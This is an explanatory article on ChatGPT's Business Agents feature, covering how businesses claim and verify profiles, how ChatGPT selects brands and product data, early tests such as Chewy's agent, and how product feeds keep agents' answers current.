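# Business Agents in ChatGPT: how they answer shoppers and what businesses learn from the chats

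## Shopping in ChatGPT before Business Agents

A Business Agent is a chat assistant inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that answers shoppers' questions on behalf of a single company. The company supplies the product and policy information and writes guidelines for the replies. OpenAI opened the feature on 10 November 2026 as part of a beta programme, Businesses in ChatGPT. For now, only eligible e-commerce and online-service businesses in the United States can publish an agent. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, puts the potential audience at 1.2 billion people a week, but that figure includes people who use ChatGPT for purposes other than shopping.

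In Business Hub, an OpenAI portal, a company can claim its business by proving to OpenAI that it owns the business or may represent it. It can then correct its details, build an agent and see how often ChatGPT mentions it. Users can open the company's business profile, a page about the company, from a ChatGPT answer. The profile carries a blue check once OpenAI has verified the company, and users can reach the agent from there. In *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI labels the agent's chats and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers.

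A Business Agent talks to a company's customers, unlike several OpenAI products with confusingly similar names that serve people inside the company. ChatGPT Business is a subscription plan that gives a company's staff a shared workspace. Workspace agents, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, run inside that plan and the Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans. They carry out multi-step jobs across a company's connected tools, and colleagues can share them across the organisation (James, 2026, *ChatGPT workspace agents launch for business teams*). In July, OpenAI also announced a programme that helps owners of small firms use AI in their own work (*Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program*, 2026).

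### How ChatGPT comes to name a business

Unless they come through an ad, shoppers reach a business's agent after ChatGPT names the business in an answer. How businesses come to be named in those answers therefore matters a good deal to companies.

According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT can show products with pictures, details and places to buy them when a question suggests that the user wants to buy something. It selects products partly from what the model can produce "before it considers any new search results", meaning what it learned from a very large body of text in training, such as which brands people associate with which products. That knowledge goes out of date, so ChatGPT can also search the web. It uses structured product data, such as prices and descriptions, from merchants or third-party providers. The selection further depends on OpenAI's safety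 and product policies and on whatever ChatGPT has stored about the user. In OpenAI's example, someone who asks for a goofy dog costume and has said they dislike clowns may see no clown costumes.

According to the help page, the weight of each input depends on the request. For example, price counts for more when a shopper states a budget of $30. The page gives no fixed weights.

Once the user selects a product, ChatGPT may list the merchants that offer it, ranked on factors such as availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the item or is its primary seller. A company can therefore appear as the maker of a product ChatGPT recommends, or as one of several shops that stock it. The first price shown is typically that of the first merchant listed, which may not be the cheapest. Merchants' price changes can also take time to appear.

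Outsiders can't tell from any of this how much the web search affects which products ChatGPT recommends. To investigate, the search consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan read the queries ChatGPT writes when it searches. ChatGPT rewrites the user's question into these queries, and their text is sent to the user's browser along with the answer, where anyone can read it with the browser's developer tools. In August 2026, he reported on 60 conversations he had examined this way in *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*. In one, he asked for the best AI note-taking app without naming any product. ChatGPT's first query already contained Granola, Notion AI, Otter, Fireflies, Fathom, Mem and Limitless. It had not yet fetched any pages, so the names cannot have come from search results. It then ran nine more searches, most of them aimed at the website of one particular product.

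To check the timing, Mohanadasan compared his first message with ChatGPT's first search query in 27 conversations. In 21 of them, the query contained brands he had not typed. He then tried 24 questions that avoided the word "best". Seven triggered no search, including general questions such as how noise cancelling works. ChatGPT searched for brands he named, but when he asked for a recommendation without naming candidates, it supplied a name in ten of eleven cases. A question about what people use "to clean floors automatically" led straight to the page of one Roborock vacuum, although he had mentioned neither the company nor the type of product.

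Mohanadasan found that 68.9% of the 119 brands named in ChatGPT's own queries appeared in the final answer, compared with 2.1% of the 515 brands whose pages ChatGPT fetched without ever naming them in a query. He describes being named in a query as "worth" about 33 times more, but the ratio doesn't measure how much the query itself contributes, because being well known probably makes a brand more likely to appear in both the query and the answer. He also changed the article's headline a week after publication. PPC Land, a trade site on digital marketing, reports that further tests had shown brands absent from every query still reaching the answer, sometimes as the main recommendation.

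Mohanadasan's sample is small and leans towards software. It comes from one paid account in Dubai over two days in July. Some results were clearly personal to that account. For example, a question about meal kits produced a search mentioning Dubai, though he had not said where he lived. Results also varied between repeat runs, with accounting software going from six vendors to one. Mohanadasan also has a commercial interest, because he sells search-marketing services and software and promotes his own free browser extension that reads these queries. He is open about all of this and calls his percentages directional. The basic mechanism is better supported, because anyone with an account can reproduce it in a couple of minutes.

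Two larger datasets suggest limits to the finding. Genezio, a vendor's site, reports that only 11.9% of ChatGPT's query sets contain a brand the user never mentioned. That is far below 21 in 27, most likely because the mix of questions differed, as Mohanadasan mostly asked for product recommendations. Search Engine Land covered a test of 1,000 product-recommendation prompts, each run ten times with web search on and ten times with it off. Search changed which products ChatGPT recommended, even among those it had named in every run without the web. With search on, an average answer included 5.2 products, but ten runs of the same prompt produced 19 different ones.

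So the model often starts with names it learned in training, then revises the list using search results, somewhat differently each time. This limits what Business Hub can do for a company. The company can add current prices and stock levels to the product data, but this doesn't change what the model has already learned. Even for the data it receives, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may use" what a business provides, according to its sign-up page, *Businesses in ChatGPT*.

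### Product data, checkout and advertising

ChatGPT began showing shopping results in April 2025. PPC Land reported at the time that third-party providers supplied the product data and largely determined the order in which merchants appeared. Direct product feeds, which are files or connections that shops use to list their own goods, prices and stock, were still only planned.

On 29 September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy goods without leaving the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the shopper tapped a "Buy" button and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. ChatGPT passed these to the merchant, who accepted or declined the order, took the payment and shipped the goods. The merchant paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase. At launch, shoppers could buy from US Etsy sellers, one item per order,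 and OpenAI promised to add more than a million merchants that used Shopify's software to run their online shops. ChatGPT and the merchants exchanged messages using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI had developed with the payments company Stripe.

OpenAI said in a post that the fee did not affect product results and that items with Instant Checkout got no preference in them. But the same post listed "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" among the factors for ranking merchants that sold the same product. The current help page no longer lists that factor.

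Instant Checkout lasted about five months. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates its removal to 4 March 2026, for both Shopify merchants and other retailers. The Information broke the news and OpenAI confirmed it, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Retail Insight Network quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Instant Checkout was "moving to Apps", which are programs that retailers build to run inside ChatGPT.

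On 24 March, OpenAI wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had lacked the flexibility it wanted to offer, and that merchants would now use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. This explanation is probably true, but the feature had other problems. Retail Systems reports that on 3 March Shopify's president told an investor conference that only around a dozen of the platform's merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, including ChatGPT. That was far short of the promised million. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) cites a WIRED interview with Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI work. He said that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was three times lower for purchases inside ChatGPT than for those where ChatGPT sent the shopper to Walmart's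 website.

ChatGPT kept using merchants' product data after its checkout ended. OpenAI extended the Agentic Commerce Protocol so that merchants could send in their catalogues and promotions, and by late March it listed Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair as connected. Shopify merchants did not have to do anything, because Shopify Catalog, the company's central product database, was already passing their listings to ChatGPT. Their customers now pay in the merchant's own online store. Business Agents also send shoppers to the company's website to buy for now, although Constantin notes that OpenAI is working with Visa on agent payments.

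While Instant Checkout was still running, OpenAI turned to advertising as another way to earn money from commercial questions. On 9 February 2026, it began testing ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. By 11 August, ads had also launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. In September, OpenAI began testing agents that companies pay to promote.

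Outsiders noticed Business Hub before OpenAI announced it. On 6 November Juozas Kaziukėnas posted a screenshot on LinkedIn of a banner inviting companies to claim their business in ChatGPT. He had seen the first traces of the feature in August, and took the banner as a sign that the launch was close. Schwartz (2026) reported this the same day in *OpenAI Creating ChatGPT Tools For Business For Analytics & Citations*, and compared the tool to Search Console, Google's free service that shows website owners how they appear in its search results. Most of the attention went to the charts of mentions and clicks, but OpenAI also promised in the banner that "your business agent" would answer customers' questions "with context you control".

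The launch came four days later and confirmed the main points. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) correctly describes a turn from selling towards discovery but dates it too late, since OpenAI had announced that turn in March. The November launch changed who could take part and how. The retailers OpenAI had named in the spring were large chains, and a merchant that wanted to send a feed directly had to apply for access. Business Hub offers self-service feeds, and any eligible business can claim a profile wherever ChatGPT is available. Rijo (2026), in *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub*, describes an even shorter process for Shopify merchants, who connect their store, review the product details imported from the catalogue, and then preview and publish an agent.

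Shopify has its own motive for making this easy. Rijo adds that a week before the launch, Shopify told investors that orders from AI searches had grown to 3.3 times their level a year earlier. It did not disclose how many orders there were a year earlier.

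## How a shopper reaches a Business Agent and talks to it

A shopper usually reaches a Business Agent from one of ChatGPT's ordinary answers. They ask a question, ChatGPT names a business, and they open the business's profile and press a button to chat with the agent. The other way is through an ad. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) describes sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad in ChatGPT.

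By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT writes the replies in the first conversation independently, and a business's agent answers only in its own labelled chat. Short accounts of the launch can leave a different impression. Rijo, for example, describes the agents as branded assistants that businesses publish "inside ChatGPT". That is accurate, since the chat runs in ChatGPT, but a reader could take it to mean that a pet shop's agent writes part of the reply when someone asks ChatGPT which dog food to buy.

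### From the answer to the chat

Many of the businesses ChatGPT names will have no agent. Makhana Mornings' *Claiming a business in ChatGPT is not buying visibility* (2026) points out that a business can appear in ChatGPT without one, and that a company must separately choose to publish one after claiming its profile. Some restaurants can claim a profile, but restaurants can't publish agents for now, so shoppers shouldn't expect a chat button on a restaurant's profile.

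The blue check on a profile means OpenAI has verified that an owner or authorised representative manages the profile, according to the text shown when a user hovers over the check. This helps a shopper tell the real company from an impostor. It doesn't mean that OpenAI has checked what the agent tells people, though it is easy to misread that way. The headline of Moore (2026), *ChatGPT is adding verified 'Business Agents' to help you shop more effectively*, applies the word "verified" to the agents themselves, which suggests more than the hover text does.

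According to Constantin, a Business Agent must tell people that it is an AI, keep prices accurate and avoid pressure tactics. It also needs the user's explicit approval for a purchase or sharing personal data.

OpenAI is vague about where the chat leads, telling businesses on its sign-up page that customers will be able to explore their options and "take the next step with your business". Makhana Mornings reports that an agent can currently explain what a company offers and link to its website, but can't complete a purchase, make a booking or check an order. The site gives no source, though the part about purchases fits Constantin's report that buyers go to the company's own website for now. OpenAI most likely wrote its approval rule for purchases with its planned agent payments in mind, since agents can't handle purchases yet.

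So the agent is more useful before a sale than after it. A customer whose parcel is late could ask about the company's delivery policy, if the company has supplied it, but would have to track the parcel elsewhere.

The agent also doesn't get the abilities of any plugin the company has, according to Makhana Mornings. A plugin connects ChatGPT to a company's services. If a travel company had a plugin that looked up live fares, its Business Agent still couldn't look them up. A shopper might then get more done by using the plugin in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation than by talking to the company's agent.

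### An early test with Chewy

On 16 November, six days after the launch, Schwartz (2026) reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT Business Agent* on a chat with the agent of Chewy, an American online pet retailer. Juozas Kaziukėnas, who had also spotted Business Hub before OpenAI announced it, had tried the agent and posted a video on X, calling it a first look at the new agents. The article includes the video, a screenshot and his notes.

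The path matched the one OpenAI describes. Chewy had a blue check, which Kaziukėnas thought looked almost identical to the one on X, and hovering over it showed what OpenAI had verified. There was a new "Start chat" button, which he says appears if the business has created an agent. He saw a notice that the business "can't see your chats or your personal info" and receives only overall usage trends.

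He then asked the agent for dog toys. It refused, answering: "I don't have a live Chewy product catalog connected." Kaziukėnas's comment was "Huh."

His surprise is understandable, because dog toys are a very ordinary thing to ask a pet shop for. ChatGPT's own shopping answers routinely handle such requests, so in this case a shopper would have been better off staying with ChatGPT's answer than leaving it to ask Chewy directly.

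Refusing was still better than inventing a list of toys, since without a catalogue the agent had no current products or stock to choose from. Kaziukėnas's notes include only that one sentence, so they don't show whether the agent then suggested Chewy's website.

The simplest explanation is that Chewy published its agent before connecting a product feed to it. The agent's statement is only moderate evidence for this, because language models are sometimes wrong about which tools and data they have. But an agent could plausibly go live without a product feed. Lily Ray, a search-marketing specialist, posted a screenshot of the tool that businesses use to build their agents, and wrote that it "pulls a lot of recommendations out of your website", so setting one up takes little effort. A company could presumably accept those recommendations, publish the agent and add the product data later.

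Schwartz entered the same query as Kaziukėnas and couldn't reproduce the result. He doesn't say which step failed. OpenAI had most likely not yet turned the feature on for his account, since he writes that only some people were starting to see it. When he tried to build an agent for his own business, he got a notice that OpenAI was "gradually rolling out this feature to different types of businesses". That notice was about building agents, so it doesn't show which shoppers can see them.

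Another possible reason, which will remain after the rollout, is that ChatGPT's recommendations vary from run to run. Two people who type the same words may get answers that name different shops, and someone whose answer leaves out Chewy can't open Chewy's profile from it. If this is common, companies can't count on shoppers finding their agents again by repeating a question.

The video makes it hard to doubt that the exchange took place. But it shows only one question to one company's agent in the first week of a beta, so it is weak evidence of how Business Agents usually perform. Chewy could also have fixed the problem since then by connecting its catalogue.

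### What the agent knows about the earlier conversation

Suppose a shopper tells ChatGPT about a large, elderly Labrador that tears soft toys apart and can't eat chicken. ChatGPT suggests a few shops, and the shopper opens one shop's profile and starts a chat with its Business Agent. Does the agent have access to what the shopper told ChatGPT about the dog?

It is unclear whether the agent receives any information from the shopper's earlier chat with ChatGPT. OpenAI keeps the two chats separate, but it could still pass the agent a summary of the first one, or it could start the agent with only the company's information and guidelines. Kaziukėnas's notes don't settle the question, because he made a plain request for dog toys, which the agent could answer without using anything he had said before.

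It is also unclear whether Business Agents use what ChatGPT has stored about a user. OpenAI says that ChatGPT uses Memory (details from earlier conversations) and custom instructions (standing requests that the user has written) for its own product results, but this doesn't mean that Business Agents do the same. People who are used to ChatGPT remembering their dog's allergy could easily make the mistake of assuming that a Business Agent will know about it too.

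Constantin reports that sharing personal data requires the user's explicit approval. Under that rule, details from an earlier chat shouldn't go to the company unless the user approves. But an agent runs inside ChatGPT, so OpenAI could in principle let it use those details without the company ever receiving them. Whether the rule covers that case depends on what OpenAI counts as sharing.

Anyone with access to an agent could test fairly easily whether it receives details from the shopper's ChatGPT conversation or from Memory. They could mention one unusual detail in the conversation, save a different one in Memory, then open the agent from ChatGPT's answer and ask for a recommendation without repeating either. If the agent used one of the details, it must have received it, and which one it used would show the source. If it used neither, that would be weaker evidence that it had received nothing,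 because it might have had the details and ignored them. Repeating the test several times with different companies' agents would help.

Until this is clear, shoppers should give the agent any important details again, especially when a wrong assumption could do harm, as with an allergy. Shoppers who return to the first conversation also shouldn't assume that ChatGPT knows what the agent told them, but they can paste in the parts that matter.

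### Comparing products

A Business Agent works from its own company's information, so it is suited to helping a shopper choose among that company's products. To compare products from several companies, the shopper needs ChatGPT's own answer. According to OpenAI's help page on shopping, users can give ChatGPT a budget and other requirements, and can ask it to compare products, explain the trade-offs between them or suggest alternatives.

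Suppose a shopper wants a two-person tent for at most $260, preferably a light one. One maker sells a 2 kg tent for $300 and a 3 kg tent for $220. A rival sells a 2.4 kg tent for $250. (The figures are invented.) If the shopper asks ChatGPT about all three, it can point out that the lightest is over budget and that the rival's tent is 600 grams lighter than the 3 kg tent for an extra $30. The rival's tent is probably the best choice for someone who cares about weight.

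Suppose the shopper asks the first maker's agent the same question. It has information about two tents, only one of which is within the budget, so it will recommend the 3 kg tent. Everything it writes may be true, and it may follow all of OpenAI's rules on prices and pressure. The shopper still ends up with a heavier tent than they needed, because the agent's comparison didn't include the better option.

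The agent is more useful once the shopper has a shortlist. It could explain what the warranty covers, or how the maker's two tents differ in ways that a general comparison might miss. OpenAI advises people to confirm several things with the merchant before buying: the final price with taxes and shipping, the available sizes and colours, and the return and warranty policies. Shoppers could ask the agent about these, as long as the company has given it the information.

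ChatGPT's broader comparison has its own weaknesses. It may give a product a label such as "Budget-friendly", which according to the help page might mean only that reviewers often mention good value, not that the product is the cheapest. It also summarises reviews from public websites, and neither OpenAI nor the manufacturer verifies those reviews.

A retailer such as Chewy sells many brands of dog food, so an agent with access to its full catalogue should be able to compare them. It might tell a shopper which of two rival foods suits a puppy. But it would lack other shops' information, so it would be unreliable for checking whether another shop sells the same bag for less. ChatGPT's own results are better for that, because they can mark the lowest price in ChatGPT's data with a "Best price" label.

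It is also unclear whether an agent may discuss a competitor's products when a shopper asks. OpenAI has a separate policy for Business Agents, but the rules Constantin lists cover disclosure, prices, pressure and approval, not competitors. If agents may answer such questions, shoppers should treat the answers with some caution, because the tent maker writes the guidelines for its agent's replies. The agent's claims about the rival's tent would probably come from the underlying model's training, which can be out of date, and the rival would have had no chance to correct them.

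## Which businesses can be verified and have an agent

OpenAI has to verify a company before the company can publish a Business Agent, and the company has to be an eligible online business in the United States. The second condition doesn't apply to profiles, so an Australian company that sells clothes online could have a verified profile with a blue check but no agent.

### How OpenAI verifies a business

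A business's owner or authorized representative may be unable to claim its profile. According to OpenAI's FAQ, which Rijo quotes, eligibility also depends on the company's industry, its location and OpenAI's "verification and integrity checks".

According to *How to claim your business in ChatGPT* (Komando, 2026), the owner signs in to ChatGPT, opens Business Hub, finds the business and starts the claim. OpenAI then offers whichever of these methods of proof apply to that business: a code sent to the business's phone or email address, a connected Shopify store, or a DNS record, which is a short line of text added to the settings of the company's web domain. OpenAI reviews the claim and emails its decision.

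All of these methods test whether someone controls something that belongs to the business. People who don't own the business can have that control, since a receptionist can answer the phone and a freelance web designer can often edit the domain settings. This is presumably why OpenAI adds an identity check, which an outside company called Persona carries out. Makhana Mornings reports that the two approvals are separate and that a business doesn't get the blue check for a claim alone. A company must also pass Persona's check before it can publish changes to its details, connect a product feed, see its insights or create an agent.

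Accounts differ on what Persona asks for. OpenAI's help article, as quoted in RecoRadar's *Should we claim ChatGPT Business Hub for our local clients* (2026), mentions "business registration details, proof of your authority or a government-issued ID". The "or" suggests that one might be enough, but Komando writes that the blue check requires a government ID. Elizabeth Rule of Sterling Sky, an agency that helps clients set up their profiles, said on a forum for local search marketers that her clients needed a video showing their face, a government ID such as a passport, and an EIN (a US tax number for businesses) or another official business number. Persona may well ask different businesses for different things, so it is safest for owners to have all of these ready.

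Rule's agency can't do this on a client's behalf, because the client has to appear in the video. Once OpenAI has approved the client, an administrator of the profile can add the agency's staff under their own ChatGPT accounts. The claim stays with the first account used. Stone (2026), in *How Crypto Companies Can Claim a ChatGPT Business Profile*, advises companies to use a work account they control, since an employee could leave and take a personal one with them.

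Companies that create a new profile must give their legal name as it appears in their registration documents, and can enter a trading name separately. They should be especially careful with the details, because a profile created through Persona goes live automatically when OpenAI approves it, and they can delete only unpublished drafts. Mistakes such as wrong opening hours might become public before the owner corrects them.

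It is less clear what OpenAI means by "integrity checks". They are probably meant to catch scams and false claims by people who have genuine documents. OpenAI also lets people dispute who owns a profile, which suggests it expects some profiles to go to the wrong person.

### Shortcuts for Shopify merchants, Enterprise customers and advertisers

OpenAI offers quicker verification to some companies it already deals with, directly or through Shopify. Merchants can connect a Shopify store from Business Hub or from Shopify's administration pages, which OpenAI says will "streamline verification". This probably saves them less work than it seems to, because connecting a store replaces the code or the DNS record, but the help article says they may still have to complete Persona's check, and so may still need a passport.

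Companies that have an OpenAI Enterprise contract or advertise in ChatGPT can claim their business through their OpenAI representative. Dynamic Business' *OpenAI just made it free to claim your business a profile* tells these companies to skip Business Hub, but OpenAI writes only that they "can" use a representative. Many advertisers may not have one, since Constantin puts their number at 100,000 and OpenAI is unlikely to have assigned a person to each. A small shop that buys a few ads will probably have to claim its profile through Business Hub, like everyone else.

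It is also unclear whether companies that go through a representative still have to pass Persona's check. OpenAI would already know a good deal about a large Enterprise customer from its contract, but not whether the employee asking to control the public profile has the company's permission, so some check on that person would still make sense.

### Where profiles and agents are available

Profiles are open to eligible businesses wherever ChatGPT is available, but the eligibility rules exclude more businesses than readers might expect, particularly those that customers visit in person.

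The day after the launch, Makhana Mornings reported that local stores and restaurants could claim a profile only if ChatGPT already had a listing for them in the United States. This excluded a restaurant in Mumbai, even though ChatGPT is available in India. On 17 November, Komando reported that, according to early testers, businesses with a physical storefront might be put on a waiting list. OpenAI seems to have since relaxed the rule for other countries. RecoRadar quotes the help article, updated on 1 December, as saying that "some listings" outside the United States can be claimed by phone number or website domain. New local listings remain "generally unavailable", so a café without an existing listing may be unable to claim a profile.

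The position in early December was roughly as follows. Every "yes" still depends on OpenAI's checks and on the company's industry.

| Type of business | Can it claim a profile? | Can it publish an agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US online shop or online-service business | Yes | Yes, once OpenAI has made the agent builder available to it |
| Online business in another country where ChatGPT is available | Yes | No |
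| US restaurant or local store with an existing listing | Yes, possibly after a wait | No, unless it also qualifies as an online business |
| Restaurant or local store elsewhere with an existing listing | Sometimes | No |
| Restaurant or local store without a listing | Generally not | No |

It isn't clear from the table how OpenAI classifies the many shops that sell both in person and online. A US bookshop with a busy website could plausibly qualify for an agent as an e-commerce business while its physical branch waits for a profile. Stone also notes that claiming a company's main brand doesn't cover its other offices or locations.

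Eligibility depends on industry as well as location. OpenAI lists the categories eligible for an agent in its Business Agents policy and has a separate policy for profiles, so having a profile doesn't mean a company can have an agent. For example, Stone explains how cryptocurrency exchanges and wallet providers can claim profiles. A US exchange is an online service in the ordinary sense, but chats about buying cryptocurrency carry risks that chats about dog toys don't, and the exchange would still need to belong to a category that OpenAI permits for agents.

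Even businesses that qualify may have to wait. Stone writes that most local trades, such as plumbers, will see a message that the "agent builder isn't available yet". A company can't tell from this message, or from the notice that Schwartz got, whether it is ineligible under the current rules or waiting its turn. A plumber may take "yet" to mean a few weeks, but OpenAI would first have to extend agents to local services.

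OpenAI plans to bring profiles and agents to more countries and kinds of business, according to Dynamic Business, but has given no dates. A company outside the United States therefore can't rely on having an agent by a particular season.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT* that Business Hub and Business Agents are both free at launch. Stone describes the profile as free "during the beta", so OpenAI could charge for it later.

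Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, anyone who breaks or circumvents the rules may also lose access to OpenAI's systems or face other penalties. These rules are general, so they presumably apply to companies that publish agents, alongside the specific requirements on matters such as accurate prices and pressure tactics. If OpenAI suspended a whole account, the penalty could be serious for a small firm that uses one ChatGPT account for both its profile and its daily work.

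### What the blue check means

OpenAI's verification steps make it fairly credible that whoever manages a profile with a blue check represents the business. To take over a well-known retailer's profile, an impostor would have to receive a code meant for the retailer or get into its domain settings or Shopify account, then pass OpenAI's review and, after that, Persona's check.

The blue check doesn't guarantee the company's goods, its prices or its agent's answers. A shop that sells flimsy tents and delivers them late can pass all these checks if its owner's papers are in order. A fraudster with a registered company might also pass, although handing over a passport would make the fraudster easier to trace.

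Similar names are a further weakness. Someone could register a company whose name differs by one letter from a popular brand's and claim a profile for it. The check would be accurate, because that person does own the company, but a hurried shopper could still mistake it for the brand. OpenAI's review may catch such cases. Shoppers can protect themselves by looking at the website address on the profile as well as the check.

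The distinction matters most where people worry about fraud. Stone suggests that many people ask ChatGPT whether a crypto exchange is legitimate before they sign up, and recommends a verified profile to distinguish an exchange from copycats. Verification does help with that, but a verified exchange can still lose its customers' money.

*Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people treat Twitter's verified badge as a sign of credibility. In two online studies, 748 and 2,041 participants judged tweets from unfamiliar accounts with or without the badge. The badge had no significant effect on whether participants would share a tweet or act on it. This is mildly reassuring, but it may not apply to ChatGPT, because judging a stranger's tweet is quite different from asking a shop's agent about something one already wants to buy. A shopper who has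 just seen ChatGPT recommend the shop may also be more willing to trust it.

A badge is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. In November 2022, Twitter began selling blue check marks for $8 a month without verifying buyers' identities. Someone bought one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free, and the real company had to apologise for the confusion. ChatGPT's identity check should make such impersonation much harder, but people who remember the episode may trust its badge too little, especially because it looks so much like the one on X (formerly Twitter).

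Impostors are also likely to target businesses. Stone warns them to expect fake emails that threaten to suspend a listing, ask the owner to "re-verify" through a link, or promise a top position in ChatGPT for a fee. This is a prediction, not a report of actual cases, but a sensible one, because owners now expect OpenAI to ask them for identity documents. Owners can avoid most of the danger by always opening Business Hub directly, not through a link in a message.

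### Claiming a profile and appearing in answers

A business doesn't need to claim its profile to appear in ChatGPT's answers. RecoRadar, which sells checks on how AI systems recommend local businesses, ran 15 audits in October 2026, the month before Business Hub opened. ChatGPT named the audited business in 40 of 90 answers (44%), even though these businesses almost certainly had no claimed profiles at the time. The sample is too small to show how often ChatGPT names a typical local business.

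OpenAI's help article also states that claiming a profile "doesn't change its visibility in ChatGPT". This is a stronger claim than OpenAI's statement that it doesn't guarantee higher placement, which would still allow for a small advantage. No outsider appears to have tested whether claiming a profile affects visibility.

The information a company supplies after claiming could still make a difference. If a tent maker cuts its price from $300 to $250 and ChatGPT gets the new price from the product feed, the tent will fit more shoppers' budgets. This wouldn't contradict OpenAI's statement, since the change would result from the lower price rather than the claim. The tent could also fit fewer budgets if the feed corrected an old price that was too low.

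Claiming a profile doesn't give a company full control of its information. Makhana Mornings points out that OpenAI can keep using other sources for the profile. Komando gives the example of a wrong address on an old directory site, which ChatGPT may still find. Owners therefore have to correct those other listings as well.

Komando suggests a simple way to test whether claiming and updating a profile improves ChatGPT's answers. Before claiming, the owner asks ChatGPT what it knows about the business, which details it is unsure of and where each one came from, then asks again after updating the profile. Komando recommends using a Temporary Chat so that the owner's history doesn't influence the answer. This is useful, but a single comparison could mislead because ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run. It would be better to ask five or ten times both before and after the update and count how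 often the address, opening hours and prices are right.

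## What a Business Agent knows and how reliable its answers are

A company's agent gets most of its information from the company, including details such as prices, sizes and stock, and its policies on delivery, returns and warranties. Correcting prices and opening hours in Business Hub therefore probably matters more for the agent than for ChatGPT's own answers, though it may improve those too.

In its guidelines, a tent maker might tell its agent to ask how many people will sleep in the tent before recommending one, and to send warranty claims to a particular email address.

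Companies should keep facts out of the guidelines. Suppose a shop writes there that delivery is free above $50, then raises the threshold to $75 in its delivery policy but forgets to update the guidelines. The agent could then give a shopper either figure.

### Building and testing an agent

The agent builder takes many of its suggestions from the company's website, so it may copy the website's mistakes. A shop's website might still have last year's Christmas terms and an old FAQ that contradicts the current returns policy. An owner who accepts the suggestions without reading them closely could publish an agent that offers last year's terms.

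The agent's information may also become outdated when the website changes. If a shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, it should update the agent's information too, unless it has seen the agent pick up such changes automatically.

Rijo reports that businesses can test an agent before publishing it. This step is important because owners can't read customers' chats afterwards to find mistakes. It makes sense for owners to start with questions they know the answers to, especially ones with exceptions, such as whether customers can return sale items, and to ask each one several times in case the answers vary.

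Asking about things the company's information doesn't cover is just as important. If the tent maker has never given a tent's packed size, the agent should say it doesn't know whether the tent fits in a cabin bag. Chewy's agent did at least this much when it refused to suggest dog toys because it had no catalogue.

### What a product feed contains

A product feed is essentially a table with a row for each item. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* includes a sample row for a blue ceramic mug from an invented shop. The row lists the mug's identification code, title, short description, brand and seller. It also has links to the product page and a picture, the countries involved, a price of "18.00 USD" and the availability "in_stock".

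Every row needs a price. OpenAI also rejects rows whose availability is missing or isn't a recognised value. A shop that doesn't know whether it has the mug must write "unknown", which doesn't count as saying the mug is in stock. This rule is sensible because an empty field would be ambiguous. But a shop that makes a formatting mistake could lose the whole row, and its agent might then tell shoppers that the shop doesn't sell the mug.

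In *Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants and developers, OpenAI asks merchants to give each size or colour of a product its own price and availability where these differ. If a shop gives only the price of its smallest dog bed, its agent could quote that price to a shopper who wants the largest.

Some gaps in an agent's information will remain however careful the shop is. For example, OpenAI's *Commerce policies* bar prescription-only medicines and supplements from product listings, although many pet shops sell them legally. If the same rule applies to the data behind an agent, the agent may lack information about some of the shop's products.

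### How often the feed changes

OpenAI's *Overview* of file uploads describes a full feed as the "source of truth" about a merchant's catalogue and recommends sending a new one at least daily. Each file replaces the last. A merchant can remove a product by leaving it out of the next file or marking it ineligible for search.

Because prices and stock can change many times a day, OpenAI recommends in a July 2026 copy of its merchant guide that merchants send their whole catalogue as a file once a day and send updates during the day through its API, a direct connection between the merchant's software and OpenAI's. Merchants with small catalogues can use the API for everything. Merchants can send promotions only through the API.

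Productsup's *OpenAI Product Feed*, a help page from a company that sells feed-management software, contradicts this. Productsup writes that OpenAI takes main product feeds only as files for now, has closed the API route to new feeds until at least late 2026, and plans to use the API later for frequent price and stock changes. Productsup's account deserves some weight because the company has to deliver its customers' feeds successfully. The API may work for some merchants and not others.

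Merchants may still be able to send files more than once a day. Lengow, another feed-software company, said an earlier version of the system accepted new data as often as every 15 minutes. But all of these descriptions concern feeds from merchants or their software suppliers in general, which OpenAI's guide still limited to approved partners in July. The self-service feeds in Business Hub probably use a similar format but could have different limits on how often a shop can refresh them.

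Shopify merchants' product data reaches ChatGPT automatically through Shopify Catalog, which should prevent many formatting errors and forgotten uploads. A new price may still not reach the agent at once, because it passes from the store to the catalogue and then to ChatGPT, and either step could take time.

### How an agent probably writes an answer

OpenAI has confirmed that products, policies and guidelines go into an agent, and that it indexes merchants' feeds so its systems can search them. It hasn't confirmed every step between the shopper's question and the reply, so the account below is an inference from retrieval-augmented generation, the method similar assistants usually use.

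Suppose a shopper asks the mug shop's agent whether it has a blue mug that can go in the dishwasher, and whether they could return it. The system searches the shop's information and finds the row for the blue mug and a paragraph about returns. It gives these to a language model, along with the shop's guidelines and the conversation so far. The model writes that the shop has one for $18, that it is dishwasher-safe, and that the shopper has 30 days to return it.

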